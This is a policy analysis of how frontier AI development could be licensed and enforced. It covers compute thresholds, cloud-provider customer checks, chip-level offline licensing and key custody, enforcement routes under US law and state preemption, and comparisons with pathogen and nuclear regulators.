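Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill would let the department choose the countries, technologies and license requirements. The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, and it applies to providers that knew or should have known about the access. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

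Two members of the House proposed a milder measure in June. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider could therefore choose not to report a customer it wanted to keep.

| Proposal | Customers covered | What the provider would do | Position in early December 2026 |
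|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Anyone above a compute threshold | Identify, monitor, report high-risk customers, cut off | Research proposal |
| Commerce Department rule | Foreign customers | Identify; report the training of certain large models | Proposed in January 2024; apparently never completed |
| SB 1047 | Anyone buying enough computing to train a covered model | Identify, assess, keep records, be able to shut down | Vetoed in 2024 |
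| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign persons | Obtain an export license where the department requires one | Passed the House; apparently not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act | Suspected foreign adversaries | Report voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |

None of these measures, including the Remote Access Security Act if it passes, would require a compute provider to check whether an American developer has a license to train a frontier model in the United States.

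### Frontier models below the threshold

A license check based on computation works only if dangerous models reach the threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used "considerably less", according to the article as quoted in a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The figure includes reinforcement learning after pretraining.

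A reply to backslashN's post suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the 10^26 compute threshold. If so, the threshold would still cover the strongest models but miss others that are nearly as strong.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The EU AI Act already uses 10^25.

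At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a provider would look for orders of around $14 million, instead of $139 million at 10^26. These orders are still large enough to notice, but there would be more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. A regulator could probably process a few hundred license checks. At 10^24, where the Center for AI Policy's bill begins to require registration, the customer might be a university department with 290 chips.

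Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the record, about 14 to 16 models would qualify each year. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it now looks like a mistake because the threshold would rise whenever one company trained a bigger model, even as efficient developers built equally capable models with less computation.

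Another difficulty is deciding which computation counts. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining once accounted for 90% to 99% of total computation. Developers now also use a lot of computation to produce artificial training data, teach a model to reason, and train one model on another's output. Rules often don't count some of this computation.

A compute provider can partly avoid that problem because it sees everything the customer runs. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computation on a whole project as on the final training run, because of experiments and corrections. A model with a final run of 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore take 1 to 2 × 10^26 in total. Lawmakers could base the license check on a customer's total use over a year, which would catch that developer even with a threshold of 10^26.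 The total would also include computation used to serve the public, but the regulator should know about a company with that much business anyway.

Other measures of a model's ability may be better for deciding what a developer is allowed to do, but a provider can't use them. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan sees value in the idea but notes that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Only the developer can measure loss, whereas the provider can calculate computation from a bill. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation only to pick out models for closer examination, and using tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. A low threshold then does less harm, because a harmless model that exceeds it can get a license quickly.

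A harder, longer-term problem is that better methods may reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. That rate is only illustrative, but McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. backslashN worries that computers outside any monitoring scheme may already be powerful enough to matter. There are many such computers, since the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A license check at the data center would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some years but not prevent it.

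### Developers that own their data centers

Google and Meta train models on their own machines, so no outside company has to approve the job. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company's data center division as a compute provider, with the same duties toward the company's own researchers as toward a customer. This would make someone responsible for keeping records, but a data center manager is unlikely to refuse a training run that the chief executive has ordered.

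A hardware register helps more in this case. If chip sellers report each large delivery and owners report transfers, the regulator knows roughly how much computing power a company has and can ask how the company is using all of it. A chip seller could also check for a license before delivering enough chips for a frontier training run.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could log every job its chips run, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the user and the purpose, for auditors to check. Dean and Larsen want to verify that companies cut the share of their computing spent on making models more capable, from 66% to 20% in their example. They think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to evade it, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

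An error of that size is tolerable for measuring such a large shift but too big for catching a single training run. If a company with a million chips could conceal 6% of its computing, it could secretly use the equivalent of 60,000 chips, enough for two of the runs in the earlier example. The regulator would need inspections and whistleblowers as well as the log.

### Several providers and foreign providers

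A developer that rents computing power from several companies may stay below the threshold at each. Bank customers used a similar tactic, splitting cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress made it a crime. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to detect developers that split their computing this way. Sharing customer data between competitors may violate antitrust law, so they suggest official guidance or a specific legal exemption, together with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two companies have in common.

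Having every provider report large customers to the regulator, which could add up the totals, would be simpler. The reporting level would have to be well below the licensing threshold. If the licensing threshold were 10^26 operations and each provider reported customers at 10^25, or 6.9 million chip-hours, even a developer that split its work equally among five providers would be reported when only half of the run was complete.

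Foreign data centers are a bigger gap. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, which was enough for a large training run in 2023. American companies owned most of them, so American law could cover much of the market. But if only the United States checked licenses, customers who disliked the checks might switch to foreign providers, and foreign governments might object to American surveillance of their companies.

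Egan and Heim recommend starting with friendly countries with many data centers, especially in Europe and Japan, and eventually creating an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. The United States could also refuse to export chips to data centers that don't check their customers. That threat works only while foreign buyers have no good alternative to American chips, and it does nothing about chips already abroad.

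### Computing for running models

A license to train does not control what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold, Biden's former reporting order and Britain's emerging rules all leave out the computation used to run a model. A model may perform much better if it runs longer on each problem or generates many answers. Ansari gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in one system but perhaps only 10^24 in another that uses more computation each time it runs.

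The same duty could cover customers that run models on a very large scale, because a provider can see 69 million chip-hours of use equally well whatever the chips are doing. The check is also fairly easy when a cloud company offers a developer's model through its catalog, since the company knows which model it is selling and can look up the release license. When a customer rents bare chips, the provider may not know which model is running on them.

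Smaller uses are much harder to check. A training customer signs a contract for months of work, while a service that runs models receives huge numbers of short requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting a developer's chip-hours. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

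### How a license built into a chip would work

A licensed chip would work like a prepaid electricity meter. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and stores a public key in it, which the chip can use to check that a license is genuine but nobody can use to create one. The licensing authority holds the matching private key and uses it to sign each license, a short message that specifies the chip, how much work it may do and the date permission ends.

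The chip checks the signature on the license and adds the allowance to an internal meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the allowance or the time runs out, the chip slows or stops until it receives a new license. A separate counter prevents the owner from reusing an old license. O'Gara and colleagues call this "offline licensing". The chip needs no permanent connection to the authority, because the owner can deliver the license by any route.

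With this design, the regulator can enforce a revocation by issuing no more licenses, without cooperation from the developer or the cloud company. But the chips keep working until their current licenses run out. A chip that averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs an allowance of about 10^21 operations for a month. If the regulator revoked the permission of the 29,000-chip developer just after issuing monthly licenses, the chips could perform another 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU threshold for an entire model. Weekly licenses would cut that to 7 × 10^24, but the regulator would have only days to repair a fault in its own system before chips around the world began to stop.

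O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder version in which chips encrypt the connections between them, which could let a regulator verify how many work together and, if necessary, limit the number. Someone who needed 29,000 chips would have to ask for permission, but the limit wouldn't affect a researcher with eight. Another milder version would have chips report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away.

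In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a broader design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering, and examine the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip. It could enforce rules about the work itself, such as a maximum amount of computation for one model, whereas simple licenses limit how much a chip does but can't distinguish a dangerous training run from weather forecasting. It could also prove to outsiders that the developer had followed the rules without revealing the developer's code, and the people in charge could update the rules.

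### What chipmakers have built so far

Many of the components needed for chips to check for a license already exist. Modern chips check the signature on their firmware before they start, and Nvidia's recent data center chips can prove their identity to a remote computer. Nvidia also sells software that lets several users share a chip and reduces performance if it can't obtain a license. In late 2025 the company built optional software that could estimate a chip's location.

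These are commercial tools, and most are designed for owners who want them to work. No AI chip on the market appears to require a government's permission to train a model. O'Gara and colleagues, who based their report on an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, treat offline licensing as a future possibility. They call for more research on tampering, privacy, cost and how long such chips would take to deploy. A new chip takes years to design, so a government that wanted this option in 2030 would have to start well before then.

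Congress has focused on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not to check for a license. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chip Security Act appears to have been one of them.

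### Who would hold the keys

Whoever controls the private key decides which chips work. Nvidia could hold it, since it already signs the software for its chips, but a private company could then disable its customers' chips. If an American agency held the key, foreign buyers would need its permission every month. An international body would be more acceptable abroad, but no such body exists, and the United States might not trust one.

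Splitting the key would reduce these risks. Cryptographers have designed digital signatures that are valid only if, for example, three of five key holders take part. The holders could be a regulator, a court, a chipmaker and two allied governments. No single holder could then approve a secret training run, or stop a company's chips by withholding its signature. But if three of the holders failed to act, even because of a technical fault, every chip in the system would eventually stop. The design would therefore need securely stored emergency licenses for hospitals and other essential users.

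### Security flaws, remote shutdown and older chips

The most serious technical objection is that the license check may be hard to secure. The person it is supposed to restrain owns the chip and may have years to examine it. O'Gara and colleagues think the protection may have to withstand attacks by governments. A flaw in the hardware could affect every chip of that model, and a software update may not fix it.

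In 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which one of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit, and outsiders later defeated the restriction on other cards. A foreign army, or a company barred from training a model worth billions of dollars, would try much harder to defeat a license check.

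Chip licenses could still be useful if attacks were expensive. Tampering with 29,000 chips without damaging them is a much bigger task than altering one. Inspectors could also check a sample of chips for signs of tampering, if they knew where the chips were.

The political objection is that governments could abuse a remote off-switch. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took two models offline without published criteria, and a government with chip licenses could stop a disfavored company without issuing an order. It could also let a foreign country's licenses expire during a trade dispute. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them too. If foreign buyers believe Nvidia's chips do have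 kill switches, they have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, which would have no American license check.

O'Gara and colleagues make the opposite commercial argument, that governments might allow sales to countries that now face restrictions if they could verify where chips are and what they are doing. This suggests an easier place to begin than a compulsory off-switch for every chip. An exporter could offer a licensed chip to a buyer who would otherwise get none, and the buyer could decide whether to accept the condition. A domestic licensing regime could start with chips that only prove how much work they have done, and let the cloud company and the courts decide whether to cut them off.

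Neither approach affects the chips already in use. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year, chips sold before the new requirement would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. Any 29,000 of them could still complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which could be enough for a dangerous training run, and better training methods would make them more useful over time. Customer checks and a hardware register would therefore have to cover the older chips until they wore out.

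## Who decides: agencies, courts and appeals

An official or a judge has to decide that a developer may not train or release its model before a cloud company or a chip that checks for a license can enforce that decision. The proposals disagree about who should decide. An agency can impose the sanction itself, ask a court to impose it, or leave it to an attorney general to ask the court. It can also act at once, on condition that a court confirms the sanction within a set time.

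### Three routes to a sanction

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission set fines itself. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of endangering the public, but only the court can make the company pay or change how it tests models. Bonta filed the case four months after the attack on Hugging Face. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, though such an order normally expires after 14 days. To keep a model offline until trial, the government would normally have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would probably cause irreparable harm.

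The Clean Air Act is an example of the compromise. If pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger and a lawsuit would take too long, the Environmental Protection Agency can order the polluter to stop. The order expires after 60 days unless the agency sues by then, in which case it lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

| Route | Example | Speed | Protection for the company |
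|---|---|---|---|
| The agency imposes the sanction | Commission fines under the EU AI Act | Hours for an order, months for a fine | An appeal, usually after the sanction has taken effect |
| A court imposes it | California's suit against OpenAI | Hours for a restraining order, often years for a final judgment | The government must convince a judge first |
| The agency acts and a court confirms | Clean Air Act emergency orders | Hours | The order lapses unless the government goes to court |

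For dangerous models, the compromise looks best. It is as fast as direct agency action, but it requires the government to start the lawsuit, which matters because a company may be afraid to sue its regulator. Anthropic disputed the June 2026 order against its models, but the court challenge came from a customer.

### Anthropic's menu

Anthropic's June framework gives lawmakers a choice between letting the agency impose remedies directly and requiring it to sue for them. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy that ended after a set period unless a court upheld it, or the courts could fast-track the lawsuit.

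The agency would look for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

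The agency could seek fines for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

An optional safeguard would confine the agency to this list of violations and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. That would have ruled out an order like the one against Fable 5, unless Anthropic or its evaluator had found a significant risk. But it would protect a developer whose evaluator was too lenient. If government testers discovered that an approved model could help design a virus, the agency could not act until the evaluator revised its finding. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Making failure of a published government test a fifth violation would be more reliable.

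### Can a court block a dangerous model?

Under the Great American AI Act draft, auditors would have referred an imminent catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, who would normally respond by going to court. The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act instead gives an auditor 72 hours after concluding that there is such a risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who then considers an emergency order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a court couldn't block a release just because an auditor had found the model dangerous. The Attorney General can ask for an injunction only to make a developer comply with the bill, and the bill doesn't directly require developers to keep risk at an acceptable level.

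The bill requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so if a company has promised in its framework to hold back a model, a judge could apparently also stop the release by ordering the company to keep that promise.

The Secretary's emergency orders resemble the Clean Air Act compromise, except that the Secretary also confirms them. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must show the company the evidence and prove that it supports the order. Ordinary court review is available only after the final order, and in 45 days the hypothetical developer earning $27 million a day could lose about $1.2 billion in sales. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company can petition an appeals court as soon as the Secretary of Homeland Security issues the order.

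When a company sues over a final FRONTIER Act order, the federal district court in Washington must set a schedule within 10 days. The court can overturn the order if the Secretary broke the law or acted arbitrarily, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. This limited review is reasonable for a technical judgment. The 45-day wait is harder to justify, since a judge could hear from both sides within two weeks while the order stayed in force.

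### Notice before an agency withdraws a license

American law restricts what an agency can do without a court. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a license holder notice and a chance to correct violations before it suspends or revokes the license. The act defines "license" to include registrations and approvals, so an agency couldn't avoid the rule by calling its permit something else.

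The exception for willful violations is fairly broad. In *Finer Foods Sales v. Block* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a produce dealer that had repeatedly failed to pay suppliers on time. The court said that careless disregard of a legal requirement counts as willful, even without bad intent. An AI developer that ignored several reminders to run a safety test would therefore have a weak claim to another chance to comply.

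The exception for public health, interest or safety would cover a model that is helping someone attack a hospital, but it probably would not cover a late audit.

Section 558(c) would protect auditors rather than developers under the FRONTIER Act, because only auditors need a license. The bill gives developers similar protection by requiring the Secretary to offer them notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional emergency order, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards.

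### Juries and agency fines

An agency that wants to fine a company may have to prove its case to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish, and the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud.

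The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let a federal agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules created technical duties with no equivalent in older judge-made law. An AI regulator could argue that skipping a required test is a similar technical violation. Its argument would be much weaker if it accused a developer of misleading the public about a model, which is close to what the SEC alleged against Jarkesy.

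On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court clarified how agencies can still set fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had penalized AT&T and Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, partly because the companies had a right to a jury before the government could enforce the penalties, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*. The jury must hear the case afresh and need not accept the agency's findings. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the companies had paid believing in good faith that they had to, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*.

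The FRONTIER Act's fines should survive a challenge under *Jarkesy* because the Attorney General has to sue for them in court. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable. If Homeland Security could collect the act's daily fines after an agency hearing, without a jury trial, a developer would have a good argument against them, particularly if the department accused it of deception. The version of Anthropic's plan in which the agency imposes fines directly has the same problem.

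Congress could copy the FCC procedure, but a company could then refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue. Collecting the fine could take years, which is too slow to stop a model that is dangerous now. The right to a jury trial doesn't generally apply to suspending a license or stopping a release, so an American agency may find it legally easier to take a model off the market than to fine its developer. States have more freedom to use agency fines because the Seventh Amendment does not bind them.

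### Who interprets the statute

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). It reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law, and that ambiguity alone does not show that Congress wanted an agency to decide instead.

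The FRONTIER Act could produce many such disputes. It requires developers to report a "loss of control" of a model but doesn't define the phrase. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) interprets it as covering any model that escapes a test sandbox, and recommends that Congress say so explicitly. If the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security adopted that interpretation and a developer objected, a judge would decide whether it was correct without deferring to the Under Secretary.

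Bullock sees a similar risk in the earlier draft. The agency might use its general rulemaking power to make developers fix problems auditors find, but a court might reject such a broad interpretation of that power, so a specific duty in the statute would be safer.

*Loper Bright* has less effect on technical findings than on an agency's reading of a statute. If an agency concludes from good tests that a model can help build a weapon, a judge will usually accept that conclusion. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to fill in details, although courts will decide how far that authority extends. A threshold of 10^26 operations leaves much less room for dispute than a standard such as "imminent catastrophic risk."

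### Are weights and outputs speech?

A developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects its model. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

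Model weights seem harder to defend as speech than source code. People can read a model's outputs, but it isn't clear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided either question.

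If publishing weights counted as speech, the choice of route would matter much more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to block a film must act quickly, go to court and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect it. Under that standard, a refusal to license the publication of weights would need prompt confirmation by a court, and 45 days without ordinary judicial review would be difficult to defend. The government would reply that it was regulating a model's dangerous abilities, regardless of the ideas the model expressed. Courts review rules of that kind less strictly.

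Courts may also block disclosure duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Test results are more factual than a company's views on hate speech, so safety reports should be easier to defend, though a requirement to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk might not be.

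### Too slow, or too partial

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a duty to pass government tests before release has little force unless the agency can keep up with the releases. It thinks the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private firms could, because there are about five frontier laboratories.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to act on a warning. The Canary Institute notes that the duty to refer an imminent risk applies only to the auditors of the largest developers, perhaps five companies. The new Under Secretary would also have little independence, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint them without Senate confirmation or a fixed term.

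Courts offer little help when a regulator fails to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer can challenge an order against it, but under this rule people at risk from a dangerous model usually can't force the agency to issue one. Congress could at least require the Secretary to answer each referral from an auditor in writing within a few days.

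The opposite fear is that officials will punish a company they dislike, as Anthropic's supporters suspected in June. Congress once might have created an independent commission to prevent this, with members the President couldn't easily fire. But the Supreme Court ended such protections for agency officials in June 2026, according to the Canary Institute. The institute also gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government dissolved by memo in January 2025 during an investigation.

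In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers shouldn't write the rules that bind them and that penalties shouldn't depend on "political whims", which leaves procedure as the main protection against both.

Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it would give developers expedited court review. A company could then defend itself by showing that a rival's model had the same ability and remained on sale. The FRONTIER Act has no explicit rule of this kind, though a court could overturn an unexplained difference in treatment as arbitrary.

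The bill does better on written reasons. Each final order must set out the facts behind it and the conditions for lifting it. If the company applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary must decide within 14 days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with sensitive material removed, but need not publish provisional ones. But the Secretary has to include a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant test methods. A Secretary who published no methods would never have to produce an assessment, so the bill should also require the department to publish methods.

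Congress would receive every emergency order within three days and a report on the use of the power every six months. These reports could expose favoritism, but they wouldn't restore a company's service.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes similar rules for the current voluntary reviews. The government would have a fixed maximum period in which to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay for more evidence, and would have to explain each choice in writing. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

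### Cantwell's principles and Cato's reply

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan on October 7 under which federal experts would write enforceable safety standards. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This is close to a release license, except that an auditor rather than an agency would decide whether the model complied.

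The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles:

- enforceable federal safety standards for development and deployment
- continuous testing and auditing
- transparency, with consequences for developers
- partnerships between government and industry
- protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions
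- international cooperation on common standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set the standards, including specialized ones for open models. They would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and agents that escape from secure tests. NIST is not a regulatory agency, so it would be an odd choice to punish companies as well. A court order sought by the Attorney General would fit the plan better, provided the court could act before a model's release.

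The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied two days later with *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026). Londoño accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules with a single national law. He argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. In August, in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño*, he also criticized the administration's voluntary, unpublished testing framework for leaving its purpose unclear.

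### What states would lose and gain

The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock expects courts would look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. The draft could therefore have overridden laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock judged the draft harmful overall for this reason, though he liked its federal rules.

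The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, covering only transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it has no end date. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it targets. The text bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", which could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones or duties that states create later. Congress should settle which meaning it intends before companies and states have to litigate the question.

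State attorneys general could no longer enforce their own states' frontier AI laws, but they could enforce the federal one. Those who signed up to receive developers' reports could sue for an injunction and for fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, which is potentially much more than under SB 53. State attorneys general would have no role in enforcing emergency orders.

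The U.S. Attorney General could also take over states' cases. A state normally has to give notice before suing, and it can't sue over violations already in a federal case. If the federal government sues after the state does, the state's case stops and can resume only if the court dismisses the federal claims without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that favored a developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply, which might leave the state with nothing to pursue. Letting the state object to the settlement before a judge would reduce this risk.

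Bonta's suit against OpenAI would probably survive, because it relies on general consumer protection and nuisance law, which the bill leaves in place.

Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it would override state law only for the specific functions that Congress takes over, and it would not let companies use compliance with federal law as a defense in state lawsuits. This is a sensible test, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly meet it, because an auditor's finding that a model's safeguards are inadequate creates no direct duty to fix them.

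The Canary Institute warns that if a court struck down the bill's disclosure duties as compelled speech, the ban on state disclosure laws could remain in force, leaving developers with no federal or state duty to disclose. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the ban if the federal duties are struck down.

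## How existing licensing regulators use these powers

Neither the United States nor Europe requires frontier AI developers to hold a license, so none has been revoked. For decades, American regulators of dangerous germs, nuclear reactors, airliners and drugs have held powers similar to those proposed for frontier AI, and some publish yearly counts of how they use them.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

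The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may possess anthrax, Ebola, ricin and dozens of other pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. It is officially a registration program but works like a licensing regime. A laboratory lists the agents it wants to hold, the rooms and staff it will use, and the work it plans to do. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory normally has to renew at least every three years. The laboratory needs separate approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

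Everyone who handles the agents must first pass an FBI records check. By the end of 2024, 8,902 people had current approval. That year, the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred from access, and four of them appealed without success.

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered laboratories and 196 inspections. The program suspended or revoked no registrations that year. One laboratory began a corrective action plan, and the program referred one for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It has made between zero and seven such referrals a year since 2015. The program also notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Nine were losses of an agent, nearly all caused by poor record keeping.

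Inspectors for the Federal Select Agent Program grade the faults they find by severity. According to the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, even a minor fault can lead to enforcement if the laboratory repeats it. A laboratory with systemic faults can volunteer for a corrective plan with target dates. If it declines, it must fix the faults within 30 days or risk suspension or revocation of its registration. The program can suspend just part of a registration so that safe work elsewhere in the institution continues.

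The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021) orders a laboratory, whose name is redacted, to stop all work with listed agents immediately and to secure its stocks against theft, loss or release. An order suspending an AI developer would need a similar instruction about model weights.

Fines can reach $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Possessing a listed agent without registration is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone the law bars from access to such agents.

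### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. The university had to report the exposure to the CDC immediately but kept it from the agency for more than a year. It reported the exposure in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, requested the laboratory's records under the state's public records law.

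The CDC stopped the brucellosis research. Then it emerged that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to Q fever, another listed disease, and on June 30 the CDC suspended all of the university's work with listed agents. Inspectors later found missing vials, unapproved experiments and people who had worked with the agents without clearance. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the program's largest fine up to then.

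The suspension was severe and fairly quick once the CDC knew the facts, but the CDC depended on an outsider to discover them. Texas A&M is a public university, so the Sunshine Project could demand its records. Nobody has the same right to a private AI company's records. The program's confidential reporting lines haven't filled the gap either, with no more than five reports in any year since 2015.

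### Resident inspectors and graded violations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and companies that use radioactive materials. It keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear plant. For reactors, it grades most findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk. It grades other violations from level IV, the least serious, to level I.

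Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 71 actions over more serious violations in 2025. In 56 cases it sent a notice without a fine, and in 12 it sent a notice and proposed a fine. The proposed fines totaled $203,400, or about $17,000 each, and none was against a reactor operator. A year earlier, the NRC issued five orders, none of which suspended or revoked a license, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

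The NRC regards the high share of notices without fines as a good sign. Under its policy, a company can usually avoid a fine for its first serious violation in two years if it didn't act willfully and has fixed the problem. The agency also negotiates, and in July 2025 it settled six apparent violations involving valves in the wrong position at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, according to the NRC. The operator agreed to wide-ranging corrective work, and the agency issued no citation or fine.

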